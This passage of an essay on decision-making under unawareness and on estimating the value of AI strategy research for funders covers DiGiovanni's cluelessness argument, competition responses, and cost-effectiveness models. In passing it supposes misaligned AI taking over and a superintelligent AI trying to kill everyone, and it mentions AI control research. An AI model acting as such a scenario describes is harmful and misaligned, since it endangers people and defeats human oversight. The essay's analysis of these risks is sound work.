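Lewis thinks hard questions about the long run are often worth studying, because more thought would probably change his answers. But in a sequence of essays, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of so many possible consequences that nobody can justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. Impartial grounds count everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. Commissioning a study is an action, so his conclusion applies to research as much as to grants.

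### The argument premise by premise

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument with three premises:

1. Normative: to prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. Conceptual: if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no argument that this value would be higher for A, higher for B or equal, and you shouldn't force a best guess.
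3. Empirical: because of unawareness, our understanding of any two actions is that coarse.

A rough weighing of consequences would satisfy the normative premise, without anyone calculating an expected value. A rule of thumb would satisfy it only if there was reason to think the rule tracked the total consequences.

The case for the other two premises depends on what people leave out when they imagine the future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and others in which it leaves humans 1% of the territory. One reasonable probability function might give these weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another might give them 0.2 and 0.8. If the first kind of future were worth 0 and the second 100 (invented figures), the hypothesis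 would have an expected value of 20 under the first function and 80 under the second. DiGiovanni keeps the whole set of functions and uses the maximality rule, under which one strategy is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under all of them.

There are also futures that nobody has imagined. A common reply is that their good and bad effects cancel out, since nobody knows which are larger. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new danger should change your view of the dangers still undiscovered, but it's unclear by how much. People may also notice some considerations more than others. For example, a bias towards action would make them think of reasons to intervene, and risk aversion of reasons not to. In a comment on the 2026 summary, Robi Rahman objected that anyone who knows the direction of a bias can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence conflicts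 and doesn't settle what the overall correction should be.

His main AI example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned. He guesses that the effect of working on it could range from lowering the chance of a lasting AI takeover by 2 percentage points to raising it by 1. It could raise the chance by making companies complacent or speeding up AI development. He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and that this is his point, because he sees no reason to adopt narrower ranges. He quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who disagree. They think no reasonable set of probabilities would include one implying that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100.

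The conclusion depends on how wide the ranges are, and there is no rule for setting their width. In a question-and-answer session, *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a reader asked what qualifies a probability function for the set. DiGiovanni replied that nobody has a complete standard for setting credences, whether precise or imprecise. When choosing among several functions would seem arbitrary, he includes them all. People with different ideas of what is arbitrary will therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

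### Why research gets no exemption

Someone who can't tell which grants do good might save money and do research, so that better-informed people can choose later. In a cautious version of this, which DiGiovanni calls "low-footprint" capacity building, researchers share their results selectively. He argues that this version has the same problem as direct interventions, because research affects what people attempt as well as what they know.

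K. Kirdan quotes one of his examples in a comment on Toby Tremlett's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the example, someone spends their free time looking for an intervention that is robust to possibilities they haven't thought of, instead of thinking about virtue ethics. The search changes which strategies come to mind, and they attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. Similarly, a funder could commission a report on licensing and then treat every problem as one for regulators.

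Unforeseen possibilities don't justify cutting a research budget, because doing nothing also has unforeseen consequences. If DiGiovanni is right, a funder choosing between research and default grants has no impartial reason to favour either. He mentions honesty and compassion as reasons that remain. He also thinks people can trust their judgement about effects on a given scale if they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar situations.

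The usefulness of an EVPI calculation therefore depends heavily on the scope of the funder's goal. A funder who wants fewer AI accidents over the next ten years can still calculate an EVPI, though the inputs may be poor. The problem is more basic if the goal is the best possible future for everyone, because payoffs such as 200 and minus 100 units leave out most of what the funder cares about.

### Learning first and choosing afterwards

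In a comment of August 24, 2026, DiGiovanni mentioned that one entry in the forum's essay competition on his argument defended low-footprint capacity building over doing nothing, and said he didn't yet accept its argument. A natural argument for learning first extends Good's theorem. Suppose you can commit to an option now or learn something first, with the same option still available afterwards. Whatever you learn, you will then keep the original option or switch to one you consider at least as good, so you should now expect learning first to be at least as good as committing. If this works for impartial comparisons, it gives a counterexample to the empirical premise, which covers every pair of actions.

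The argument works with imprecise credences if you plan in advance, as Ye recommends, to keep the original option unless the evidence makes another one better at every probability in the range. This plan's expected value is at least as high as that of committing now, whichever probability is right.

The table applies this plan to the invented funding decision, with a free study that is right 80% of the time.

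| Range of credence that X is beneficial | Option the funder would commit to now | Result that would change it | Gain from the study, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.9 | Default grants | Favourable | 8 to 68 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | X | None | 0 |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | Either | None | 0 |

In the first row, learning is better than committing throughout the range. In the last row, the range is so wide that neither conclusion would settle the choice. Learning then neither helps nor harms, so even a small fee would make it a mistake. DiGiovanni thinks impartial comparisons involve this kind of severe imprecision.

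Like Good's theorem, the argument holds only if learning removes no options and has no large consequences of its own. Suppose the study in the first row has side effects worth anywhere from minus 10 to plus 10 units. Studying first could then leave the funder as much as 2 units worse off or as much as 78 better off, so maximality no longer settles whether to study first.

AI strategy research can nearly meet the first restriction if it finishes before the decision is due, like the six-month study for the board that votes in nine months. It can still remove options through hiring, because someone who spends two years on strategy isn't available for technical safety work during that time.

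The second restriction is harder to meet because strategy research is often meant to influence people. A private memo to one funder has fewer side effects than a public report that changes how companies view their rivals. A funder whose goal is limited to the next few years might reasonably judge the memo's side effects to be small. On DiGiovanni's impartial view, even the memo does not meet the restriction, because it might affect the far future in ways that matter more than its intended effects.

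The argument also does not guarantee that your later self will share your goals. A foundation's next director might use an excellent study to pursue something its current board would oppose. In the passage Kirdan quotes, DiGiovanni warns against treating future selves as "perfectly coherent extensions of our current selves".

### Exploring with an unknown deadline

*The Learning Trap* (2026), a competition essay that Dan Pandori posted, argues that learning can be the better choice even when it may do harm. According to its authorship note, the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay, and Pandori checked the code and reproduced the results. The essay accepts the normative and conceptual premises for isolated decisions, but disputes the empirical premise for policies that people follow over time.

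In its first simulation, agents could repeatedly try ten interventions of unknown value or choose a safe option worth zero. An agent that acted only when an intervention looked good at every probability in its range never acted in 300 runs, and so learned nothing. An agent with the same range that picked at random among the permitted options did about as well as one with precise credences. This simulation gave agents feedback on the true value of what they tried, which nobody gets for effects on the far future. A second simulation removed the feedback, and acting on best guesses then did no better than tossing a coin.

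The essay's main argument uses a third model. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per step, or explore an unfamiliar one. If the new field is good, it yields 2 units per step. If it is bad, the agent loses 50 units once and goes back, having also missed one step of the familiar field. With T steps in total and a probability p that the new field is good, the thresholds given in the essay match the condition

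p × T > 51 × (1 − p).

Exploring is therefore better when p is above 51/(51 + T), where T is the number of steps. This threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps and 0.09 for 500. With 500 steps, an agent that puts p between 0.15 and 0.9 should explore, because exploring is better at every probability in that range.

In his reply below the essay, DiGiovanni denied that he recommends inaction and objected that nobody knows T, the number of steps. With p at 0.15, exploring is better only if T is above 289, so the comparison is unsettled again if T might be 200 or 500. It is also unsettled if the possible loss is much larger. With a possible loss of 1,000 units, exploring for 500 steps is better only if p is above two thirds.

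He also objected that the agent learns everything it needs from one contact with the new field. Real researchers may discover one important consideration while missing others that would reverse the conclusion. The objection is strong because a discovery can be worth almost nothing while many possible reversals remain. Pandori replied that the disagreement is now an empirical one about how clueless people are and how hard it is to become less clueless. That seems right, and the simulations can't settle the disagreement because their designer chose how much the agent would learn from each contact.

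### Why learning would be different here

In a comment of August 21, Kirdan also questions the empirical premise. Kirdan writes that in most fields, people who combine learning with rest and other ordinary activities do better than people who do nothing, even though learning sometimes backfires and their future selves aren't perfect copies of their present ones. Kirdan asks why impartial altruism should be an exception, granting that gaining knowledge takes resources and that new information can widen a range, but not seeing why these problems would be bad enough here to cancel the usual advantage.

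In Tremlett's thread, DiGiovanni came closest to answering this on September 1, when Michael St Jules asked whether he had ever taken an action that he should have preferred on impartial grounds, such as thinking a little more about how interventions backfire, or breathing. DiGiovanni answered, "I think no," because he believes any action's unintended effects on the cosmos are far larger than its intended ones.

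His earlier work gives a fuller reason. A chemist who learns more chemistry can check the results and draw on many past successes, but nobody has seen how research in one century affects welfare everywhere for the rest of time. This explains why success in other fields is weak evidence that learning will help here. It doesn't identify anything about learning that makes it especially likely to backfire, so Kirdan's point is still somewhat persuasive for anyone who thinks the ranges should be narrower.

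Vasco Grilo tested DiGiovanni's view with a more extreme case, a choice between killing the 100 people who would do most to reduce uncertainty about comparing actions and giving them $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. DiGiovanni finds it very hard to deny that, all things considered, you should give them the money. He denies only that an impartial comparison of consequences justifies this preference. Many readers will take this as evidence that one of his premises is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that the total consequences are too complex for anyone to trust an intuition about which action has better ones.

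### Where trustworthy guesses end

In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay on the judges' shortlist, Buhler (2026) asks when a best guess stops being trustworthy. In his story, a train's passengers face a different choice at each stop. At the first, they can press a button that would certainly make humanity vanish, and those who think extinction is bad can confidently refuse. At the next, they can stop a superintelligent AI from trying to kill everyone. If they don't, the AI might fail and leave survivors better prepared for later threats, but this seems too unlikely to matter. Such effects matter more as the threats become less deadly. Buhler's main character leaves the train long before the passengers must choose whether to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

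The essay rejects the empirical premise only as a claim about every imaginable choice. Buhler leaves open whether the premise holds for every choice people actually face, but asks why it should if it fails for some imaginable ones. One commenter replied that the clear cases are clear because their descriptions already include the long-run outcome.

DiGiovanni accepts that some artificial cases are clear. In one, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, you are trapped with a puppy in a box that will implode in ten seconds, and you can choose whether to kick the puppy. DiGiovanni says he wouldn't be clueless there, but can't think of a real case like it. Richard Ngo had raised a similar worry, that ordinary decisions also involve unawareness. DiGiovanni answered that guesses stop being trustworthy when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This principle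 is usable, but applying it still takes judgement.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026), another shortlisted essay, treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply. In that model, people can estimate how unaware they are and become less so by deliberating longer, which challenges the empirical premise. The model is promising for considerations that follow from what people already know, such as Dai's argument about solving legible safety problems, but it seems less suited to facts that nobody has found yet.

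West also questioned DiGiovanni's historical evidence during the AMA. DiGiovanni thinks past discoveries that reversed earlier conclusions suggest that more are coming. West replied that people in effective altruism had known about many of the supposed surprises for years, and that discussions in 2026 were mostly more precise versions of those in 2016. DiGiovanni suggested one example of a clear reversal, the realization that campaigns against beef may lead people to eat smaller animals, and so many more of them. West remembered reading about this in a 2007 post. DiGiovanni answered that people had been only vaguely aware of such risks and had given them too little weight.

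If West is right, research that estimates known risks more precisely could be quite valuable, because fewer surprises remain that could overturn its estimates. DiGiovanni says enough information and theory could in principle end cluelessness, although the bar seems very high. He adds that rapid AI progress probably makes the far future easier to reason about now than it was centuries ago.

### Other ways to compare wide ranges

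The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). Thornley won first prize for an essay that challenges the normative premise and also argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. If an action isn't best under any probability function in the set, some lottery between other actions has a higher expected value under every function in the set. For the invented funder with a probability range of 0.4 to 0.9, buying a perfect answer for 80 units was such an action. On Thornley's view, the funder is justified in preferring the lottery, so at least one preference is still justified. A funder could use his argument to rule out overpriced research without knowing which probability is right.

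One of the judges, Jesse Clifton, called this "a really neat argument" but doubted that people could identify such actions in practice or that they must prefer lotteries. He also gave little weight to an action that is best under one probability function but may be terrible under another. DiGiovanni said he didn't yet accept the argument.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, raised Lewis's objection that a single outlying probability can block a comparison. This disputes the all-or-nothing comparison that DiGiovanni uses in defending the conceptual premise. One of Vinding's alternatives measures how strongly the ranges support A over B by

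(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B).

For the invented funder, following the free 80% study is worth 108 to 168 units, and scaling up X without the study is worth 20 to 170. Vinding's measure divides the difference between the midpoints of these ranges by the sum of their half-widths, which gives (138 − 95) / (30 + 75), or about 0.41 in favour of the study. He suggests that such measures would support research and flexible resources.

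Clifton worried that the ends of the ranges are too vague for this. The same measure gives X a score of −0.07 against default grants, which slightly favours the grants. Raising the lower end of the credence range from 0.4 to 0.5 changes the score to 0.17, which favours X.

In the other second-prize essay, a writer called Impartial Partially rejects the normative premise and proposes considering each affected person's interests, setting aside those for whom the effect is unclear. DiGiovanni said the essay made him more favourable to this approach, though he doubted it would give much practical guidance, because a donation probably helps some future people and harms others.

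The three judges, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Andreas Mogensen, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge wrote the argument and credits another with some of its key points.

### Inquiries DiGiovanni still recommends

DiGiovanni nonetheless expects some research on his argument to have a high value of information. He would prioritize the normative premise and the claim that people shouldn't always force a best guess, because few writers have said exactly what standard people with limited knowledge should use to judge actions. He expects less from further work on whether credences should be precise, which philosophers have already debated at length, or on the empirical premise, where disagreements often come down to intuitions that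 are hard to explain.

These inquiries could change how people allocate resources. If people may ignore consequences they are clueless about, DiGiovanni thinks they should arguably favour work with near-term benefits. If they should form best guesses about all the consequences, they need to look for interventions that still seem good after accounting for as many strange considerations as possible. If the argument doesn't apply to some cautious options, such as saving money until the evidence improves, they should choose those.

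He also suggests a study that a funder could commission now. Researchers would test forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often discoveries have overturned past conclusions, then see which methods hold up best as reversals become more common. The results would help people who reject his conclusion but worry about relying on ordinary forecasting methods for a world transformed by AI.

He denies that we have an impartial reason even to think more, but he still recommends inquiry because he isn't certain of the empirical premise, and so says only that we are "probably" clueless, and because he values being honest about the reasons for a decision. A funder who is equally unsure might try to wager that the argument is wrong. Suppose a study is worth 14 units if the argument is wrong, and anything from minus 1,000 to plus 1,000 units if it is right. With a credence of one half in each,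 the study is worth between minus 493 and plus 507 units. The wager works only if the funder can narrow that range or has another reason to set it aside.

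## Estimates of the value of additional strategy research

A funder who can set that range aside still has to decide how much research to buy. There are several published methods for estimating this, but the ones that give numbers were not designed for AI strategy. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, collects models he built mainly with medical research and nuclear fusion in mind. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* takes its examples from global health and animal welfare, while 80,000 Hours' *Global priorities research* assesses the value of comparing all the world's problems. Rozendal and colleagues cover AI strategy, but their model has no numbers. A funder therefore has to adapt these methods, and the results depend heavily on how much money the research findings would direct.

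### Questions of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt assumes, as a simplification, that each question has a fixed difficulty, D. Researchers answer it completely once total spending reaches D, and spending less achieves nothing. The model is for people who don't know D even to within a factor of ten. Roughly, this means they wouldn't give any tenfold range, such as $50 million to $500 million, more than a 30% chance of containing D. He suggests that they spread their credence evenly over the logarithm of D, so that each doubling of total spending is equally likely to bring success.

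Suppose researchers have spent z without finding the answer, and the chance of finding it before total spending reaches y is p. The chance of finding it by the time spending reaches some amount s between z and y is then

p × ln(s/z) / ln(y/z).

The chance of success from one extra dollar is the slope of this curve at s = z, which is

p / (z ln(y/z)).

To apply this to the invented decision, suppose the field has spent $50 million on whether X helps or harms, and has a 20% chance of finding out before spending reaches $500 million. Another $1 million then adds 0.2 / (50 × 2.30), or about 0.17 percentage points, to the chance of an answer. If an answer is worth the full EVPI of 60 units on a $100 million budget, the extra $1 million yields 0.10 units. Spending it on default grants would yield 1 unit, so the funder shouldn't fund the research.

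If the answer would determine how $10 billion is spent and returns are constant, the same $1 million yields about 10 units and is an excellent purchase. The break-even budget is about $960 million, or $3.2 billion if funders act on only 30% of findings.

The table varies the guesses one line at a time. All the figures are illustrative, and they assume that funders act on every finding.

| Assumptions | Chance added by $1 million, percentage points | Break-even budget |
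|---|---|---|
| $50 million spent, 20% chance by $500 million | 0.17 | $960 million |
| $50 million spent, 20% chance by $5 billion | 0.087 | $1.9 billion |
| $50 million spent, 2% chance by $500 million | 0.017 | $9.6 billion |
| $5 million spent, 20% chance by $50 million | 1.7 | $96 million |

A tenfold error in y only doubles the break-even budget, because the budget depends on y through a logarithm. A tenfold error in p, or in the estimate of how much researchers have already spent, changes the budget tenfold. A neglected question can therefore be worth studying at a much smaller budget, provided it isn't neglected because it is hopeless.

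These values apply to the next $1 million. A large programme is worth less per million on average. Spending another $50 million, which would double total spending, has a 6% chance of finding the answer, so it breaks even only if the answer would guide about $1.4 billion of spending. If the programme fails, the funder should become more pessimistic, and the next $1 million would add only about 0.09 percentage points to the chance of finding the answer.

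### Bringing an answer forward

The calculation so far assumes that the funder makes a single budget decision and will have the answer by then only if the extra research finds it. But other researchers may find the answer later anyway, and funders may keep using it for years. Cotton-Barratt values research in that situation by how much sooner the answer arrives.

If researchers would find the answer in a year when the field spends R, an extra dollar today brings it forward by 1/R years. Suppose spending is now R₀ a year and grows at a steady rate. The chance of success is then the same every year until total spending reaches y, because the logarithm of total spending rises at a constant rate. Adding up the possible years gives a simple approximation for the value of an extra dollar,

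pB / (R₀ ln(y/z)),

where B is the annual benefit of having the answer. The growth rate cancels out. Faster growth makes success likelier each year, but also means that an extra dollar brings the answer forward by less.

For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its current level. The formula gives a benefit of $22 per dollar, and he takes this as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

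Nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for AI strategy, but R₀ can be roughly estimated from two sources. 80,000 Hours' earlier estimate was that dozens of people work on AI macrostrategy, and Rethink Priorities budgets $181,000 a year for each of its staff. At that rate, 55 people would cost about $10 million a year. If spending has grown by 25% a year, the total so far is $50 million, as in the invented example. An extra $1 million then brings forward the benefit of an answer by about three days on average. For the extra $1 million to be worth more than default grants, the answer would have to guide about $190 million of spending a year.

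There may not be enough time for the whole calculation to apply to AI strategy. At 25% growth, total spending takes about ten years to reach $500 million. If funders make the important choices within four years, research that succeeds later is worth nothing to them, and the break-even budget rises to about $290 million a year.

### How well the difficulty model fits

Cotton-Barratt assumes that people can recognise success. Engineers would know if they had built an economical fusion reactor, but researchers may never know that they have settled whether licensing helps or harms, because another consideration could reverse their conclusion. They can also make useful progress without settling it, and Cotton-Barratt agreed in a comment on the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that success is not always well described as all-or-nothing. If success meant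 an answer that is right 80% of the time, it would be worth 34 units to the invented funder instead of 60, and the break-even budget for a single decision would rise from $960 million to $1.7 billion.

Breaking a question into parts doesn't necessarily reveal how hard it is, because, as Cotton-Barratt warns, one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. For example, researchers could fairly quickly measure how far Chinese models trail American ones and still be far from knowing how the Chinese government would respond to an American pause.

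The even spread over difficulties is a guess. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that logarithmic returns are an assumption added to the basic method of judging a problem by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers how this assumption can mislead when someone gives a problem a middling chance of being solved because they think it is either almost impossible or very easy. Extra work then does less good than they would expect, because it is unlikely to change the outcome in either case. Forethought concludes that this lowers the value of such work modestly. AI strategy could easily have questions like this, if later AI systems will answer some of them with little effort and nobody can answer the others.

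The inputs can also change with the analyst's mood. *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* applies the model to research to stop most of the ageing of cells. Its guesses imply a cost of about $110 per year of healthy life, slightly worse than the best direct health programmes. The model's author adds that his previous attempt, for a conference talk, came out a couple of orders of magnitude better and that he must have been more optimistic that day. A funder should therefore treat a break-even budget of $960 million as a reason to look closely at budgets in the hundreds of millions or low billions, rather than as a cut-off.

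### How much money an answer could direct

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose AI safety giving adds up to roughly $570 million in 2025, with two figures missing, and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because some of the funders give to each other. Several of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates. For example, the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's own estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind it.

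Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, but it splits its budget among many grants. Manifund counts 189 grants from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, worth $324 million, an average of about $1.7 million. A $1 million study of a single typical grant would almost never be worth its cost. To be worth that much, a study has to answer a question that is relevant to many grants, such as whether work on legible safety problems leads to earlier deployment.

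Research on a single question would have to guide more than half of the 2026 total to reach $960 million. If funders act on 30% of findings, the amount needed is $3.2 billion, which is more than the whole total. So on the illustrative assumptions, an extra million for an already well-funded question is hard to justify from one year of philanthropic spending. The case is stronger if the answer stays useful for several years, or if governments or companies act on it, since the list leaves out most of their own safety spending.

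Philanthropic budgets may also grow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic wealth could fund $37 billion to $100 billion a year in spending. An answer that directed between 3% and 9% of that would reach the $3.2 billion threshold each year. But most of the money may go to other causes, and Chuzeville uses a model to estimate how much would reach AI safety.

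Timing can make the relevant budget much smaller than the annual total. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. A study that began in July and took a year would not have affected that commitment. Budgets can be hard to predict, even for the people who run them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million through one track of its 2026 round, according to Manifund, and recommended $31 million.

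### Changing a funder's mind

Rethink Priorities skips the question of how difficult the research is and estimates what a report will do to a funder's grants. Its model multiplies these factors:

- the chance of finding a funder to work with
- the chance that the report recommends a change
- the chance that the funder follows the recommendation
- the money per year that the funder could move
- the extra good per dollar from the recommended programme
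- an adjustment for the chance that the recommendation is wrong
- the number of years before the funder would have changed anyway

The analyst then compares the result with the cost of the project, including staff time spent looking for the funder.

In the first example, a funder spends $1 million a year on programmes that avert one DALY for every $20,000. Researchers have a 90% chance of producing a report that recommends a change, and the funder has a 30% chance of following it, for a combined chance of 27%. The recommended programme averts a DALY for $250, and the recommendation has a 99% chance of being right. Without the report, the funder would have switched a year later. Rethink Priorities calculates that the report averts about 1,004 extra DALYs on average. At $88,000 per project, that comes to about $89 per DALY.

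The $88,000 looks like a mistake. The example assumes 2.5 staff for eight weeks plus a quarter of a year spent finding the funder, which at $181,000 a year costs about $115,000, the figure given in the second example for identical staffing. At that cost, the first project comes to about $115 per DALY, which is just outside, rather than inside, the range Rethink Priorities uses for comparison, the $50 to $100 per DALY that GiveWell estimates for its recommended charities. The second example, in which a funder moves from $1,000 to $100 per DALY, still comes to about $50. The fourth example is also inconsistent, because it states a 45% chance that the funder changes course, but its factors of 30% and 99% multiply to about 30%, which is the figure used in the results.

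The model may be most useful to AI strategy researchers for choosing which funders to approach. Persuading a funder to move from $20 to $10 per DALY averted does more good than persuading one with the same budget to move from $6 to $5, because each dollar averts an additional twentieth of a DALY instead of a thirtieth. Research for a government that spends its AI safety budget badly could therefore be worth more than research for a specialist foundation, if the government is roughly as willing to listen.

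The single chance of being right is harder to transfer. The 80% study's advice to drop X has only a 63% chance of being right, not 99%. If the hypothetical funder follows that advice 30% of the time, the study is worth about 10 units instead of 34.

Rethink Priorities lists many limitations of the model. The model ignores the cost of winding down old grants, the option of investing the money, the responses of other funders, and the likelihood that researchers find the easiest improvements first. Doubling the number of years before the funder would have changed anyway doubles the estimate, and that number is very hard to know. Rethink Priorities advises against taking even a funder's own account of it literally.

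The model also works well only for research that estimates the cost-effectiveness of interventions. It is hard to use for foundational questions, such as what discount rate to use. For these, Rethink Priorities suggests comparing all of a funder's grants before and after the question is answered, or lowering the estimated chance of influence if more research would be needed first. An analyst could apply either method to macrostrategy, but would have to guess nearly every factor. Rethink Priorities' broader cross-cause cost-effectiveness model covers existential risk and can be used to value research projects, but its wider scope doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

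### Guesses about whole fields

In a much broader judgement, 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that better prioritisation by governments, nonprofits and international organisations could lower extinction risk by between 1% and 10%, or raise global economic output by more than 10%. It estimates that $5 million to $10 million a year is spent on global priorities research, and guesses that doubling this would achieve about 1% of the full benefits. The profile is undated, and its budget figures come from 2015 to 2018.

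Multiplying these guesses together gives a reduction in extinction risk of 0.01% to 0.1% for an extra $5 million to $10 million a year. It isn't clear whether the percentages are shares of the existing risk or percentage points. If the existing risk is 10%, the research is ten times as valuable on the second reading as on the first.

The guess about economic output implies very high returns. The profile puts world output at around $75 trillion a year, so 1% of a 10% increase would be $75 billion a year, or at least $7,500 for each dollar of research. Returns that high would justify almost any programme, which suggests that at least one of the guesses is too optimistic. The weakest may be the assumption that better research leads governments to make better decisions.

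The 1% guess also makes the difficulty model's result less favourable. The invented example used a 6% chance that doubling all past spending would produce an answer. A 1% chance would raise the break-even budget from $960 million to about $5.8 billion.

80,000 Hours supports its case by citing spending that such research has already influenced. In its largest example, the British government reallocated £2.5 billion towards research on the diseases that cause the most suffering, a change the Global Priorities Project had advocated. 80,000 Hours concedes that the project played only a small part in that process. The example shows that large budgets can be redirected, but 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how much better the new spending was than the old.

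In an older version of the profile, 80,000 Hours argues that a serious attempt at the research would be useful even if it failed, because people could then rule it out. This is true only if they would otherwise have spent much more on it. 80,000 Hours also acknowledges there that its parent charity carried out such research, and that it might keep believing in the work because it had already started.

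LongtermWiki, an AI-assisted reference site on AI safety and long-term priorities, estimates its own value at a far more modest $100,000 to $500,000 a year. Its reasoning is that information changes decisions much less often than people expect. A site's estimate of its own value is weak evidence, though the usual incentive is to give a higher figure.

### Early and late in a field's life

Rozendal and colleagues expect progress in a field to follow an S-shaped curve, whereas Cotton-Barratt's formula in the difficulty model makes the first dollars the most valuable. They expect progress to be slow at first, because researchers have to untangle the questions and settle on concepts, and then to speed up as answers lead to better questions. Once the big questions are solved or look hopeless, they expect research on tactics to become more valuable. Their rule of thumb is to work at the highest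 level that is still sensitive to new information, which they think is strategy.

If they are right about the shape, the return on a small grant can be a misleading guide to the return on a larger one. Suppose a field's total value follows an invented S-curve, 100 / (1 + e^(−(s − 50)/10)) units, where s is spending in millions of dollars. Another million adds about 0.45 units both in a young field at $20 million and in a mature one at $80 million, which is less than default grants would yield. But the next $30 million adds 45 units in the young field and only 4.5 in the mature one. A funder would have to commit to the larger programme in the young field to get the higher return, and needs some way of telling which field it is in.

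The forum discussion of their essay shows how hard that is. Max, a commenter, thought that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that researchers had already found nearly all those that this kind of work could reliably uncover. He told Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the essay, that Convergence could prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. That would be a fairer test than arguing about the shape of the curve, but the two would first have to agree on what counts as valuable.

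Rozendal and colleagues also list ways strategy research can do harm. It could give dangerous ideas to malicious people, or exaggerate how uncertain everything is, so that careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead. They think such harm is less likely than harm from direct action, because strategic advice is general and leaves more time to correct mistakes. None of the numerical estimates above accounts for these risks.

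### Learning how to decide

A funder might also want to know the value of research on how to make decisions. In *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, Harris (2021) asks when it is valuable to learn which decision theory is correct. He separates uncertainty about what will happen from uncertainty about what matters and about which risks are worth taking. His essay on information addresses the last of these.

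To compare decision theories, Harris assumes that they agree about the value of guaranteed outcomes and disagree only about gambles. In the invented decision, default grants are worth 100 units under any theory. X is worth 110 units to someone who maximises expected value, but only 47 units (−100 + 0.49 × 300) under the cautious rule in Ye's example, which squares the chance of getting the better payoff.

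Suppose the funder thinks each rule equally likely to be correct and averages the values they give. X is then worth 78.5 units, so the funder makes default grants. If a philosopher could show which rule was correct, the funder would be equally likely to choose X or default grants, and could expect 105 units. Knowing the correct rule is therefore worth 5 units in this decision, compared with 60 units for learning whether X helps or harms. But the funder could use that knowledge in every later decision about risk, so its total value might be much larger.

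The averaging is itself a choice about how to decide, so someone could be uncertain about it too. Harris studies higher-order theories for handling this uncertainty and shows that free information about decision theory is not always valuable. Learning that a pessimistic theory is correct, for example, may make every option look worse without changing which is best. He also identifies a condition under which free information would be worth accepting according to every decision theory.

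Harris leaves out information about what matters, because it may not be possible to compare value across moral theories. He argues in another essay that such comparisons are only sometimes possible. When they aren't, a funder can't measure research on values and research on strategy in the same units.

### If AI makes research cheaper

There seems to be no published measurement of how far AI systems have reduced the cost of AI strategy research. The closest evidence comes from business. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) reports that current models can generate and assess strategic proposals, but it lists causal reasoning among their significant limitations and predicts that adoption will depend partly on whether people can verify the results. The limitation in causal reasoning matters for AI strategy because most disagreements in the field are about what a policy would cause.

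If AI doubled the research that $1 million buys, the break-even budget in the first example would fall from $960 million to about $480 million. If people still had to check every causal claim, and checking made up half the cost, even free drafting would only double what the money buys, so a much larger saving would require AI to do the checking too.

Falling costs are also a reason to wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending a dollar on research now with keeping it for a year and then doing the same research. Waiting earns interest at a rate i, which should also include any fall in the cost of research, but gives up the chance of having the answer a year sooner. The two are equal when total spending so far is

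z = kB/i, where k = p / ln(y/z).

Suppose an answer would direct $100 million a year, with an annual benefit worth $60 million of default grants, and k is 0.087 as in the invented example. At 3% interest, researchers should keep spending now until total research spending reaches about $174 million. If the cost of research will halve within a year, a dollar held until then will buy the same research and leave 53 cents, so they should stop at about $10 million. The field in the example has already spent $50 million, so in that case it should wait. The invented board can't wait a year, because it votes on its $100 million in nine months.
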